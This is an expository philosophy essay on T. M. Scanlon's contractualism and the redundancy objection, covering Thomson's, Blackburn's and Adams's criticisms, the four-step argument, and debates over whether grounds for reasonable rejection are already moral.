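# The redundancy objection to contractualism: is an act wrong because it is unjustifiable to others, or because of the harm it does?

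## Scanlon's account of what it is for an act to be wrong

The central idea of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is that an act is wrong when the person who does it could not justify it to others. Philosophers also use the word "contractualism" more broadly, for any view that bases morality on agreement. Scanlon proposed his theory in a 1982 article, "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", and developed it in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. He offered it as a rival to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness or well-being overall. He meant it to cover only the part of what people call morality that concerns what they owe to one another, which leaves out such matters as the neglect of one's own talents.

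A persistent objection to contractualism, the redundancy objection, is roughly that the harm an act does already makes it wrong, and that its being unjustifiable to others adds nothing. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on exactly what Scanlon claimed.

### The formula and its parts

In Scanlon's 1998 wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it "would be disallowed by any set of principles for the general regulation of behaviour" that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". In other words, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.

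Scanlon's account depends on which principles people have good reason to refuse, not on whether anyone has actually agreed to them. The talk of agreement is therefore a little misleading, and in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) Scanlon somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" for that reason. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, explains why actual agreement isn't the test by starting from a cruder view, on which an act is right if the people it affects actually accept the justification for it. Some people are so modest that they will accept less than everyone else, or even put up with outright mistreatment. The cruder view implies that nobody wrongs them, whereas on Scanlon's view the mistreatment is wrong because they could reasonably reject what they in fact tolerate.

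A *principle*, in Scanlon's usage, is a general claim that certain considerations are, or are not, sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A principle about promises therefore covers the kinds of reason that could justify breaking one, as well as the requirement to keep them, and it may leave to judgment exactly when those reasons are sufficient. Scanlon assesses principles rather than single acts because people have reason to care about what it would be like to live with a general permission or requirement. Giving up ten minutes for a stranger is a small loss, but a principle that required it on every occasion would shape a person's whole life. People also want to be able to count on others not to treat them in certain ways, and one person's restraint on one occasion does not give them that assurance.

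Scanlon says he uses *reasonably* in a plainer sense than the moral praise it suggests, and he compares it with reasonable belief. It is reasonable to believe something if one has sufficient reason to, given the information one has, and a person who ignores plain evidence is unreasonable without being wicked. Similarly, a person can reasonably reject a principle if she has sufficient reason to refuse it after taking account of others' opposing reasons. Scanlon supposes that she is also trying to find principles that other people with the same aim could not reasonably reject, so she cannot reasonably reject a principle merely because it is a nuisance to her.

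Scanlon calls this form of justification interactive, and contrasts it with the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's. Gaus asks whether each citizen has reason, by her own standards, to prefer a given rule to having no rule in that area of life. A single person who thinks the poor undeserving can block a duty to help them on Gaus's test, whereas on Scanlon's that person has to consider the reasons the poor have for wanting help.

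Reasons for rejecting a principle must be *personal* and *generic*. A reason is personal if it concerns how living under the principle would affect the objector's own life. She may not object on behalf of a group, or because the world would be a worse place. Scanlon said in an interview with Luc Foisneau, *The path to What We Owe to Each Other*, that he set this limit because the kind of wrongness he has in mind involves a complaint that some individual would have about how others treat her. A reason is generic if anyone in the objector's position would have it, whatever their particular aims and tastes. Suikkanen gives the examples of bodily harm and being unable to rely on other people's assurances about what they will do.

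Loss of well-being is one ground for rejecting a principle, but not the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes a burden by race with one that distributes the same burden at random. The person who bears the burden is equally badly off materially under either principle, but he has a further objection to the racial one because it treats his race as a ground for burdening him and so fails to respect his status as a person.

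As Suikkanen reconstructs the 1998 procedure, one finds the people whom each candidate principle would burden most and compares their objections one to one, without adding up the objections of different people (a restriction Scanlon has since loosened). The principle that survives is the one whose most burdened person has the weakest objection.

### A stranger in a pond

The duty to rescue is one of the easiest cases for this account. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from his 1998 book, is roughly that if you can prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it is wrong not to. The standard illustration, from Peter Singer, is a passer-by who sees someone drowning in a pond and could pull the person out, but would get wet clothes and be late for work.

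Suppose the passer-by walks on. To decide whether that is wrong, we compare a principle that permits people in such a position to walk on with one that requires them to help.

The person in the water has about as strong an objection to the permissive principle as anyone could have, since she may well die under it. Anyone else could also object that they might one day fall into a pond and couldn't count on a passer-by to help. These objections are personal because they concern what would happen to the people who make them. They are also generic because they don't depend on anything particular to the person drowning.

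The passer-by on the bank objects to the principle requiring help because he would lose a pair of shoes and half an hour, and would have the small continuing burden of being ready for such occasions. These are real reasons, but he is supposed to be looking for principles that the person in the water could not reasonably reject either, and they are not sufficient to refuse a requirement when refusing it leaves people to drown. She could reasonably reject any principle that permits walking on, so walking on is wrong.

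The verdict depends on the burden of rescue staying small over a lifetime as well as on the day. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon imagines someone who lives near a pond where children often play unsupervised and who frequently walks past it. The requirement to rescue might be very burdensome for that person, and more so if other passers-by fail to do their part. Scanlon does not settle how heavy the burden must be to excuse walking on, but he thinks it gives people reason to reject a principle that allows everyone to do nothing about the pond when a fence or a lifeguard would protect the children and spare the neighbour. The Rescue Principle also takes account of the sacrifices a person has made in earlier rescues, so its demands are not unlimited.

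### Two questions for one theory

Most people already know that the passer-by should wade in, and Scanlon does not claim to have discovered it. He wants his theory to answer two questions together. The question of content is what people are thinking about when they judge acts right or wrong, and hence which acts are wrong. The question of acceptance is what reason people have to treat those judgments as normally overriding, even when they would much rather do something else.

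Moral standards can require agents to make sacrifices, and Scanlon points out that they also limit what people can demand of others. Someone who badly needs help but is not morally entitled to it must therefore have sufficient reason to accept this limit, just as agents must have sufficient reason to accept their sacrifices.

A complete and consistent list of wrong acts would not settle whether we should accept it, since it might only state what a society had drilled into its members. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, uses the example of flossing to show what is missing. The demand that one floss has whatever importance avoiding gum disease has, and the reason to avoid imprudent acts in general is that they damage one's own well-being. It is surprisingly hard to explain as simply why one should avoid wrong acts.

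Utilitarians have a simple account of wrongness, on which an act is wrong if it fails to bring about the most well-being. Scanlon thought this left something out. When he read Singer's article on famine, he thought about how much good he could do for starving people, but he was also struck by a seemingly separate thought, that it would be *wrong* not to help them when helping would cost him so little.

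Any attempt to say what that separate thought is faces what Scanlon calls Prichard's dilemma, after the British philosopher H. A. Prichard. Suppose someone asks why she should avoid acting wrongly. Answering "because it is wrong" or "because it is your duty" takes for granted the authority she is asking about. Answering "because honesty pays" gives her a reason, but the wrong kind, and in *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) likens it to a bribe.

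The label is slightly unfair to Prichard. In his 1912 article, he attacked the idea that one needs an argument to get from the facts of a situation to a conclusion about what one ought to do in it. He did not separate the moral "ought" from the "ought" of rationality, so on his view, a person who knows her duty has nothing further to ask about what she ought to do.

Rieder (2015), in *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma*, observes that the difficulty is not strictly a dilemma, because answers can be more or less informative and more or less relevant to morality. "It will make you happy" is a poor reason to act rightly, but it is more relevant than "it will use more of your facial muscles". Scanlon needs an answer that is recognisably moral and still gives the questioner information she did not assume in asking.

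Scanlon appeals to the value of a relationship he calls mutual recognition, in which people live with one another on terms that none of them could reasonably reject. If someone complains about how a principle affects her, the others can reply that they took her reasons for objecting as seriously as anyone else's. He thinks people have good reason to want to live this way. Politika's *Rightness as Justifiability*, an expository essay on the theory, connects the idea with guilt, which Scanlon thinks involves feeling estranged from the person one has mistreated.

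Mutual recognition simply consists in living with others as contractualism requires, and Rieder argues that this puts too much morality into the explanation for it to tell anyone why morality matters. The worry is fair, but by Rieder's own measure Scanlon's answer is better than "because it is wrong", since people can see why they would want a relationship with others, and the answer doesn't rely on an outside incentive to be moral.

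### Wrongness as unjustifiability

Unjustifiability can answer both questions only if it is closely tied to wrongness itself. In 1998 Scanlon held that for an act to be wrong is for it to be unjustifiable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished this from the features that make the act unjustifiable, such as the pain it causes. Unjustifiability is a *higher-order property*, one that a thing has because it has some other property. For example, nobody could justify tormenting a prisoner for amusement to the prisoner, because it is cruel, but on Scanlon's view the wrongness of the act is its unjustifiability and not its cruelty.

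The claim is attractive partly because it identifies something that wrong acts have in common. A beating and a broken promise hurt people in different ways, so it would be hard to explain from the injuries alone why both belong in the single category of wrong acts. Scanlon can say that in each case the person who did it could not justify it to the person it was done to.

Hieronymi uses a small example to show how harm fits into Scanlon's account. It would be wrong for someone to stomp on her foot for fun. The obvious explanation is that it would hurt, and she thinks any acceptable theory has to preserve that explanation. But her dentist hurts her fairly often and does nothing wrong, so the explanation must include more than the pain. A utilitarian would add other effects of the two acts, while Scanlon appeals to principles. The pain gives anyone in her position grounds to reject a principle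 that permits such stomping, and the stomper's amusement is not sufficient reason to reject a principle that forbids it. Stomping on her foot therefore violates a principle that no one could reasonably reject, and on Scanlon's account its wrongness consists in that violation.

Utilitarians can agree that right acts are justifiable to others. *What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon*, a discussion of the book, notes that Scanlon anticipated this. They disagree with him about the order of explanation. For a utilitarian, an act is right because of the happiness it produces, and justifiable because it is right. Scanlon instead explains right and wrong in terms of justifiability.

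Scanlon has not always kept to the 1998 wording. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon wrote in 2004 that he should not have presented contractualism as an account of the property of moral wrongness, and proposed instead to treat it as a view about which standards to use in evaluating actions and what reasons support them. Yet the 2025 paper again describes contractualism as an account of "what it is to be right or wrong", so it is unclear how much he has given up.

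### Kinds of reason

Scanlon and the utilitarian can agree that the passer-by has a reason to wade in but disagree about what kind of reason it is.

An *outcome-based* reason comes from how good or bad an act's results would be. If a donation would save fifty people from going blind, that is an outcome-based reason to make it. An *agent-neutral* reason is the same for everyone. A stranger's agony, for example, gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so. An *agent-relative* reason refers to the person who has it. If Ben has promised to meet Ann's train, he has a reason to be on the platform that other people do not share. The terms can overlap. Utilitarians, for example, appeal to reasons that are both outcome-based and agent-neutral.

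Prichard thought that outcome-based explanations of duty often fail even when they identify the right act. In a passage that Hurka (2014) quotes in *Prichard on Moral Obligation*, he asks whether people think they ought to pay their debts because payment would produce something good, such as material comfort for the creditor, and answers that they plainly do not.

Scanlon also distinguishes his view from rule consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates the principles whose general acceptance would have the best results. In the interview with Foisneau, he grants that both theories explain rights and duties by the interests they protect. But rule consequentialists think an interest matters because it is good or bad that people's lives go a certain way, whereas Scanlon thinks it matters because people have reasons to want, or object to, certain kinds of treatment. A rule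 consequentialist would therefore say the passer-by should help because a death is a bad outcome. Scanlon starts from the drowning person's own reason for wanting rescue, which is agent-relative because it concerns what would happen to her.

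## The redundancy objection, premise by premise

The best-known example in this debate comes from a footnote in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990). Thomson asks what makes it wrong to torture babies to death for fun. She says she cannot bring herself to believe the reason is that rules no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Her target was Scanlon's 1982 article, since his book did not appear until 1998.

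### Three early statements

Thomson distinguishes the judgment that an act is wrong from the judgment that it is wrong *because* it has some feature. She allows that it is arguably a necessary truth that acts are wrong when they meet Scanlon's condition, but she doubts that they are wrong because they meet it. Her objection therefore doesn't require an act that is wrong but justifiable, or the reverse. Her impression is that the explanation runs the other way, and that people would agree to forbid torturing babies because it is so plainly wrong.

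Later in the book, Thomson makes a different claim while discussing an unconscious man called David. A tree has crushed David's leg, and a doctor can save his life only by cutting off the leg at once. Thomson thinks the doctor may operate because David will otherwise die and nothing else about him, such as a deep religious objection to surgery, outweighs that fact. She rejects the explanation that the doctor may operate because David would consent. A man might consent to having his throat slit because he has the mad idea that he killed Cock Robin, the bird in the nursery rhyme, but she argues that this would not make it permissible to slit his throat. And if someone shook David awake, he might be in too much pain to think clearly and might refuse, but the operation would still not be wrong. In a footnote she applies the point to Scanlon, suggesting that whatever makes it true that no one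 could reasonably reject some rules is also what justifies the rules, and that "the reference to agreement can drop out".

The two footnotes start their explanations from different facts. In the one about torture, people would forbid the act because it is wrong, which leaves its wrongness unexplained. In the one about agreement, some further fact explains both why the rules are justified and why no one could reject them. The second account is the more serious threat to Scanlon because it offers a replacement for his explanation.

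Thomson's cases about consent do not carry over to Scanlon's theory, however, because they concern what people would in fact agree to. The man with the delusion has ample reason to reject a principle that lets others slit his throat, whatever he would say if asked. Scanlon's theory does not rest on agreement, so he could drop the reference to it. This leaves open whether the theory could also do without the reasons for rejection.

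The British philosopher Simon Blackburn raised that question in a 1999 newspaper review of Scanlon's book. If it is reasonable to reject someone's principles because they lead to vast inequalities of wealth, he asks, why doesn't the inequality itself make the principles wrong, without any appeal to a hypothetical agreement? He adds that Scanlon seems to have conceded the point for natural objects. Scanlon grants that the grandeur and beauty of something like the Grand Canyon give people compelling reason not to damage it, and that imagining a trustee objecting on its behalf would add nothing. Blackburn suggests that misery, pain and death may likewise provide compelling moral reasons by themselves.

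Neither example is ideal. Suikkanen (2005) points out in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* that inequality as such is not a personal reason, so nobody can reject a principle merely because it produces inequality. The canyon differs from a person in pain because there is nobody in its position to whom one could justify flooding it. That gives Scanlon some basis for treating the two differently, but it does not show that the badness of pain needs the idea of justification to make an act wrong. Blackburn posed the objection as a set of questions and praised Scanlon for facing them, and Hieronymi notes that Blackburn did not endorse it.

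Robert Merrihew Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, makes a different complaint, that the theory is circular. He thinks Scanlon has described a good way of thinking about what people owe to one another. He also says circularity would not be a serious worry if Scanlon wanted only a criterion for telling which acts are wrong, because a criterion may draw on other moral judgments. But Scanlon wants to say what wrongness *is*, so he has to explain reasonable rejection without relying on judgments about which acts are right and wrong.

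Adams tests this with harmless free riding, which is breaking a rule that enough other people follow for its benefits to continue. For example, one household might water its lawn during a ban that all its neighbours observe. Scanlon says that people can reasonably reject a principle permitting this because it is unfair. Adams replies that some unfairness is too minor to be worth forbidding, so Scanlon presumably means that free riding is unfair enough to be *wrong*, and that is the judgment he was supposed to explain. Adams thinks Scanlon's best reply is that free riding is unfair enough that people can reasonably require one another not to do it. But Adams thinks this amounts to judging that it is right to impose the requirement, and that explaining one judgment by another so similar makes little progress.

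He finds the same difficulty in Scanlon's principles, which often require judgment about whether a reason is sufficient. Someone deciding whether an excuse for breaking a promise is good enough seems to be deciding whether breaking it for that reason is wrong. If so, applying a principle requires a judgment about wrongness, just as choosing one does.

Adams shows that these judgments are close to one another, but Hieronymi argues that to establish circularity, the critic must show that the only way to decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle is to ask whether the acts it forbids are wrong. That claim seems too strong even for free riding. We can ask how much a watering ban burdens the people who follow it, and what they would lose if anyone could opt out, before deciding whether opting out is wrong.

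### The argument in four steps

The same argument appears in Thomson's second footnote and Blackburn's first question. The version below follows Stratton-Lake's *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy* (2003) and uses a letter for whatever feature of the act the critic has in mind.

1. An act is wrong only if people could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it.
2. They could reasonably reject such principles because the act has some feature F, such as causing a baby to suffer and die.
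3. F is enough to make the act wrong.
4. So the act's being unjustifiable adds nothing to the explanation of why it is wrong.

The first premise comes straight from Scanlon's theory, and Thomson has no quarrel with it.

Scanlon accepts the second premise for cases like Thomson's. In a footnote to his 1998 book, which Hieronymi quotes, he replies to Thomson that what makes the torture wrong is whatever would make it reasonable to reject any principle allowing it, in this case the baby's needless suffering and death. The premise is less straightforward for other acts. Scanlon discusses breaking a promise in order to help a third person who would gain more than the promisee would lose. People have strong reason to reject a principle that allows this whenever the gain is larger, because promises would then be useless as assurances. They object to the effects of a general permission, even if this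 particular breach harms the promisee very little. F would therefore have to include facts about the permission as well as the act.

The third premise is disputed and can be read in two ways. It might mean only that F makes the act wrong. Scanlon agrees with that, since he thinks F makes the act wrong *by* giving people grounds to reject principles that permit it. Or it could mean that F makes the act wrong on its own, whether or not it gives anyone such grounds. The conclusion follows only if this second claim is true, and Scanlon denies it. The first claim doesn't make unjustifiability redundant, just as a match that burns down a barn by setting fire to the hay doesn't make the hay redundant.

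Thomson's example makes the stronger reading look obvious, and Hieronymi admits that appealing to reasonable rejection can seem like a perverse kind of overkill when the act is this horrible. But even here it is hard to say what F is. The dentist example showed that it can't be pain alone, and it can't be horribleness alone, since emergency surgery may be horrible. Needless suffering is a much better candidate, but Hieronymi points out that one would still want to know what "needless" means and how acts that cause needless suffering are related to wrong acts that don't.

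Scanlon can say that suffering is needless when nobody has a good enough reason to insist on a principle that permits it. A utilitarian can say that suffering is needless when it produces no greater benefit, which doesn't involve principles or anyone's grounds for rejecting them. Calling suffering "needless" therefore supports neither side until we know which definition is right.

### Three charges under one name

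Critics who call contractualism redundant may be making any of three charges. The *explanatory* charge is that an act's being unjustifiable explains nothing about why it is wrong. The *circularity* charge is that one can't tell whether an act is unjustifiable without first knowing whether it is wrong. The *motivational* charge is that an act's being unjustifiable gives people no reason against it that they did not already have. The explanatory charge is the one in the four-step argument, and Adams makes the circularity charge. Blackburn's remark about misery, pain and death is closest to the motivational charge, because it is about reasons for acting.

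An account can answer some of these charges and still be open to another. Suppose Scanlon is right that, when the passer-by at the pond walks on, the wrongness of his act consists in its being unjustifiable. The explanatory charge then fails. The circularity charge also fails, because the person in the water objects to a permissive principle on the ground that she would drown, and we can see that this gives her reason to object without a prior view about right and wrong. But the passer-by can see that she is drowning, and this seems to be all the reason he needs to wade in. It isn't clear that realizing he couldn't justify walking on gives him a further reason.

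Stratton-Lake thinks Scanlon is in roughly this position. He answers the explanatory charge by saying that Scanlon was telling us what wrongness is, not what makes particular acts wrong. But Scanlon also holds that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it, so his critics can still insist that F is the only such reason. Stratton-Lake had proposed that Scanlon stop treating wrongness as itself a reason, but McNaughton and Rawling argue in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?* that this does not succeed. In *Why Is Contractual Procedure of T. M. Scanlon Not Redundant?*, Wang (2025) objects that Stratton-Lake's approach would mean morality is no longer an independent source of reasons.

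Free riding raises the opposite difficulty. A household that waters its lawn during the ban does no noticeable harm, so harm to others does not give it sufficient reason to stop. The watering's being unjustifiable to others could supply that reason. But if Adams is right, we cannot tell that it is unjustifiable until we have decided that it is wrong.

Some critics add that contractualism is not fundamental. Nicholas Southwood's *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* makes this charge as well as that of circularity, arguing that Scanlon's account presupposes considerations more basic than itself. Scanlon more or less agrees. He says that claims about reasons are the bedrock on which his theory stands, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand", and that he doesn't see how anyone could go deeper. This objection seems less damaging than circularity would be, because an explanation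 of wrongness in terms of reasons can still be informative about wrongness even though it has to stop at reasons.

Suikkanen divides the objections into two kinds. One, which he calls *procedural* redundancy, is the complaint that people cannot work out which principles are open to reasonable rejection without relying on moral views they already hold. It covers both the explanatory and the circularity charges. One version of the complaint concerns the grounds people give for rejecting principles, such as cruelty, which already sound like moral grounds. Another concerns how people compare those grounds. To apply Scanlon's Rescue Principle, for example, someone has to decide what counts as a dire plight or a moderate sacrifice, and the critics suspect that people decide this by consulting their existing views about helping others.

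*Motivational* redundancy is the same as the motivational charge. Suikkanen describes how critics can turn Scanlon's remarks about Singer's famine article against him. They can reply that if utilitarianism cannot account for his sense that it would be wrong not to help, neither can an inability to justify oneself by principles that no one could reject. The thought that people are starving and one is doing nothing about it seems closer to the source of the feeling, and it could move a person to help without any theory. Scanlon does not deny that people often act directly on such thoughts. Hieronymi goes further in his defense, saying that a person who refrained from torturing babies mainly because it was wrong, in Scanlon's sense, would be monstrous. But if people should be moved mainly by the suffering, critics can fairly ask what wrongness adds to their motivation.

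Suikkanen counts seventeen philosophers who made objections of this sort after Scanlon's book came out, and finds the number somewhat surprising, because the book had already tried to answer Thomson. The worry is widespread, but the seventeen don't all make the same argument. Adams, for example, complains about circularity, and Blackburn only asks the question.

### Where redundancy could enter

In *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, Paletta (2014) asks where in contractualist reasoning something non-contractualist could provide the whole explanation, rather than answering the critics one at a time. He identifies three places: the objections people have to a principle, the assessment of those objections, and the force of wrongness as a reason. His general reply is that whatever the critic points to in these places either falls short of what contractualists mean by wrongness or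 depends on contractualism.

He begins with a man who sleeps with his best friend's fiancé. The man can object to a principle requiring loyalty to friends because it limits his freedom to do what he wants. His friend has a stronger objection to leaving loyalty to each person's discretion, since close friendships depend on trust. The man therefore violates a principle that no one could reasonably reject. A critic will say that the disloyalty and the pain it caused explain why he acted wrongly, without any comparison of objections.

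Paletta answers by changing the circumstances. Suppose the relevant principle tells people to betray a friend when doing so prevents a terrorist attack. The betrayal is still disloyal and painful, but it is justifiable because the potential victims of the attack have a much stronger objection to forbidding it than the friend has to permitting it. Disloyalty and pain are therefore not enough to make an act wrong, and the third premise is false if F stands for them. Letting F stand for all the objections that people have to a principle does not help either. People can have objections even to a principle that no one could reasonably reject, so reaching a verdict requires judging which objections are stronger, not just listing them.

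This reply works well against a critic who names a single feature such as pain, but less well against Thomson. She explains why the doctor may operate on David by citing both the fact that he will otherwise die and the fact that nothing outweighs it. A critic could likewise say that the man's betrayal is wrong because it is disloyal and nothing as important as preventing an attack counts in its favour. Paletta could reply that this is the contractualist comparison. But the British philosopher W. D. Ross also thought that we reach conclusions about duty by comparing opposing considerations, and he did not ask who could reject which principles. Scanlon needs to show that comparing objections to general principles explains something that directly comparing the reasons for and against the act does not. He tries to do this in his discussion of promises, since a comparison of what two people gain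 and lose from one breach leaves out people's reasons for wanting to rely on promises in general.

A further problem is how contractualists decide which objections are stronger. If they use a standard, the critic can say that this standard is what really makes acts wrong. If they don't, their verdicts look arbitrary. Philip Pettit suspects that some common standard lies behind the verdicts. Paletta replies that reasonableness demands taking other people's interests into account, and that what this requires depends on the setting. It may be reasonable to reject a principle that lets a judge favour relatives in court, but not one that lets the same judge favour them at home. He concludes that there is no single fixed standard for the critic to point to.

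That conclusion does not follow from the example. A rule requiring people to produce as much well-being as possible is a fixed standard, and it would probably also forbid favouritism in court and allow it at home. Paletta has shown that contractualists need not appeal to a fixed standard, but has not shown that no such standard would fit their verdicts.

Suikkanen defends the assessments differently. He agrees that they follow no formula but argues that people can still criticise them for getting the facts wrong. For example, someone might reject an extensive duty to help because constant calls for aid would leave no room for a life of one's own, but taxes, welfare services and fire departments let people meet much of that duty without being interrupted. In a passage he cut from his book, Scanlon wrote that people often exaggerate the sacrifice of paying higher taxes. People can also criticise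 an assessment for inconsistency, as when someone treats a burden as a strong objection in their own case and a weak one in another person's. These checks weaken the charge of arbitrariness, but they don't rule out Pettit's suspicion, because well-informed and consistent assessments might still all follow some unstated standard.

Paletta identifies the objections, their assessment, and the force of wrongness as places where redundancy could enter, but he argues in detail only about the first two. He gives no separate defence of the third, so the passer-by at the pond may still have all the reason he needs to help before he thinks about justifying himself to anyone.

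## Whether the grounds for rejecting a principle are already moral

Suppose a manager likes to mimic a new employee's stammer in front of the other staff. On Scanlon's account, this is wrong if someone in the employee's position could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. She might object that such treatment is cruel. But cruelty already sounds like a moral failing, and if people have to know what is cruel to apply Scanlon's test, they need a good deal of moral knowledge first. She might object instead that the mimicry humiliates her and makes her dread coming to work. Anyone can understand that objection without a view about right and wrong, but a critic will say that humiliation and dread are harms, and that the manager acts wrongly because he causes them.

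Contractualists face a dilemma about what people may cite against a principle. If people may cite moral considerations, the test seems to presuppose what it was meant to explain. If they may cite only things like pain and loss, wrongness seems to rest on harm alone. To avoid both problems, contractualists need objections that are not judgments about wrongness but that depend on more than the amount of harm.

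### Why nobody can object that an act is wrong

In the simplest version of the circularity charge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, anyone may reject a principle because it permits wrong acts. The principles that nobody can reject are then just the ones that permit no wrong acts. To find them we would need to know which acts are wrong, and if we knew that we wouldn't need the contractualist test. Contractualists reply that wrongness is a verdict, not something that happens to a person, as a broken leg is. People reach that verdict by comparing what happens to different individuals under different principles, so they can't cite it before they have made the comparison.

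The British philosopher Derek Parfit turned this into an explicit restriction on Scanlon's theory. *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (Everson 2007) discusses Parfit's example of a principle that forbids seriously injuring some people to spare others worse injuries. Someone defending the principle might say she has a right not to be injured for other people's benefit. Parfit thinks she would be relying on her belief that it is wrong to injure her in this way. But if such injuries are wrong because nobody can reasonably reject the principle against them, their wrongness can't also be the reason nobody can reasonably reject it. Parfit compares this circular reasoning to holding oneself in mid-air by pulling on one's bootlaces.

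Everson considers whether both explanations could hold if they were of different kinds. To work out what the words of a language mean, a theorist has to start from what speakers use whole sentences to say, even though the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words. Similarly, the wrongness of an act might be our evidence that people can reject any principle permitting it. Everson concludes that the parallel fails because the speakers of a language can't all be mistaken about what their words mean, whereas a principle might fit every moral judgment we have made and still be one that people could reasonably reject.

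Our moral judgments can't be what makes a principle open to rejection, but they can be evidence that it is. Scanlon says in his 2025 paper that when contractualism conflicts with a considered judgment about right and wrong, we might revise the judgment, change our minds about which reasons count for rejecting a principle, or give up the theory. Someone who is sure that it is wrong to injure one person to spare others can take her certainty as a sign that there is an objection she hasn't yet put into words. She still has to find that objection, which might be that people have strong reason to want control over what happens to their own bodies.

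### What the limit to personal reasons keeps out

Another objection to a principle is that following it would not maximise the good. This objection need not mention wrongness, so Parfit's restriction does not obviously exclude it. But Scanlon could hardly allow it, because if people could always reject a principle when some alternative would have better results, only the principles with the best results would survive. A rule consequentialist could then fairly say that the results alone determine which principles survive, and that asking what people could reject adds nothing.

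Ridge (2001), in *Saving Scanlon*, argues that critics who call reasonable rejection an unhelpful "epicycle", a needless extra loop in the explanation, have misunderstood which reasons Scanlon admits. He allows that their objection might be sound if the grounds for rejecting a principle had to be agent-neutral, but Scanlon requires them to be agent-relative. The employee objects that *she* will be humiliated, not that the world will contain more humiliation. Suikkanen lists the forms such objections can take: my pain, my hurt feelings, constraints on my life and projects, harm to my friends. He concludes that the theory is substantive, because excluding other reasons affects which principles survive.

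Everson gives an example in which Scanlon's limits on the grounds for rejecting a principle could make a difference. Ancient trees stand along a road, and cutting them down would save some drivers' lives. People who enjoy the trees can cite their enjoyment against a principle that requires felling them, but on Scanlon's view nobody can cite the beauty of the trees itself. The enjoyment might justify the deaths only when combined with the beauty.

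Everson takes this as a reason to reject the limit to personal reasons. He argues that we could just as easily define a kind of wrongness that considers only the interests of one's own family. It might then be "wrong" not to bribe a university to favour one's brother, but this would have no bearing on whether one really owes him the bribe. He also thinks the rest of Scanlon's theory doesn't support the limit. If the employee has sufficient grounds to reject a principle, anyone looking for principles that nobody could reject should reject it too. It doesn't matter who she is either, because her grounds must be generic. Everson thinks this leaves only an ordinary judgment about whether the reasons for the principle are good enough, and he sees no basis for excluding impersonal reasons from that judgment.

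Everson's objection is serious, but it is not the redundancy objection. If he is right, Scanlon's test leaves out reasons that matter and sometimes gives the wrong answer, which a redundant test could not do. Suikkanen makes the general point that refuting a commitment of this sort would show contractualism to be mistaken, not redundant.

Suikkanen also recognises that Scanlon can't defend the limit just by saying that it avoids redundancy, and he suggests two other motives for it. One is that people find their reasons mostly in their own projects and relationships, so considering other reasons would require them to step outside their own point of view. The other is that the limit explains why small benefits to many people do not justify a large burden on a few. The second motive is awkward given Parfit's restriction, because it comes close to choosing the rules of the test because of the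 moral verdicts they produce.

Scanlon's own motive seems better. He wants to describe the wrongs that some individual could complain of, and nobody is in the position of the trees. Everson's family morality has no similar rationale, since an applicant who loses a university place to the brother has as much to complain about as anyone in the family. But this only partly answers Everson, who thinks impersonal values can affect even what we owe the drivers.

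Ridge's argument also leaves half of the dilemma unresolved. "This is cruel to me" and "this is unfair to me" are about the objector's own life, so a limit to agent-relative reasons does not exclude them. *Saving Scanlon* allows that people can have moral as well as non-moral grounds for rejecting a principle, but if moral grounds were the only acceptable ones, they would explain the wrongness by themselves and the rejection would be irrelevant.

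### Cruelty and unfairness

The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as cruelty *thick*. The facts determine whether a thick concept applies, and when it does, people have reason to act in a certain way. "Wrong" is much thinner, because someone who hears only that an act was wrong learns almost nothing about what happened.

Suikkanen proposes that only the descriptive part of a thick concept should count as an objection. People who object to cruelty must be able to recognise it, so they must know what cruel acts do to their victims, such as causing severe physical or psychological damage. The victim cites that damage, and other people's reasons for wanting to be free to cause it are rarely strong enough to justify it. Someone who calls the act cruel is then claiming that nobody could justify the damage. On this proposal, the employee objects to the humiliation and the dread,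 the manager can offer only his amusement in reply, and the word "cruel" gets its moral force from the comparison between the employee's objection and the manager's reply.

Williams doubted that anyone could divide thick concepts in this way. According to Suikkanen, he thought that people can't learn when such a concept applies without also learning and accepting its normative force, and that splitting it into a description and a general "ought" would probably damage the ethical knowledge it gives them. The examples make his doubt plausible, since surgery can hurt far more than mimicry, and a thick-skinned person might suffer no lasting damage from the manager's jokes. It is hard to see how someone could pick out the cruel acts by their effects alone, without noticing what is vicious about them.

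Suikkanen is too quick to dismiss Williams's fears as unnecessary, but he may not need to refute them. Williams's argument makes it doubtful that a single neutral description fits all cruel acts. A contractualist needs only to find, in each case, something about the treatment that the victim has reason to object to. Someone who could not define cruelty could still understand the employee's complaint. Suikkanen argues in a similar way about unreasonable treatment. Thaddeus Metz had claimed that people might reject a principle because it allows others to treat them unreasonably. Suikkanen answers that we would first want to know what was unreasonable about the treatment in the given instance, and could then assess that.

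Unfairness is a harder case, because sometimes the person treated unfairly suffers no injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive as long as at least 90 per cent of people keep off it. One principle allows the members of a privileged racial minority to walk on the grass and forbids everyone else. A woman outside the minority might object even if the alternative she prefers is that nobody walks on the grass. She would gain nothing material from the change, since either way the lawn survives and she has to keep off it. If all she can say against the first principle is that it's unfair, she seems to be citing a moral verdict.

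The encyclopedia's answer is that she is complaining that the principle gives weight to an inappropriate distinction, not that it is unfair overall. People could judge overall unfairness only after comparing everyone's complaints. Suikkanen similarly says that victims of discrimination can object both to the concrete effects on their lives and to being held to different standards from other people.

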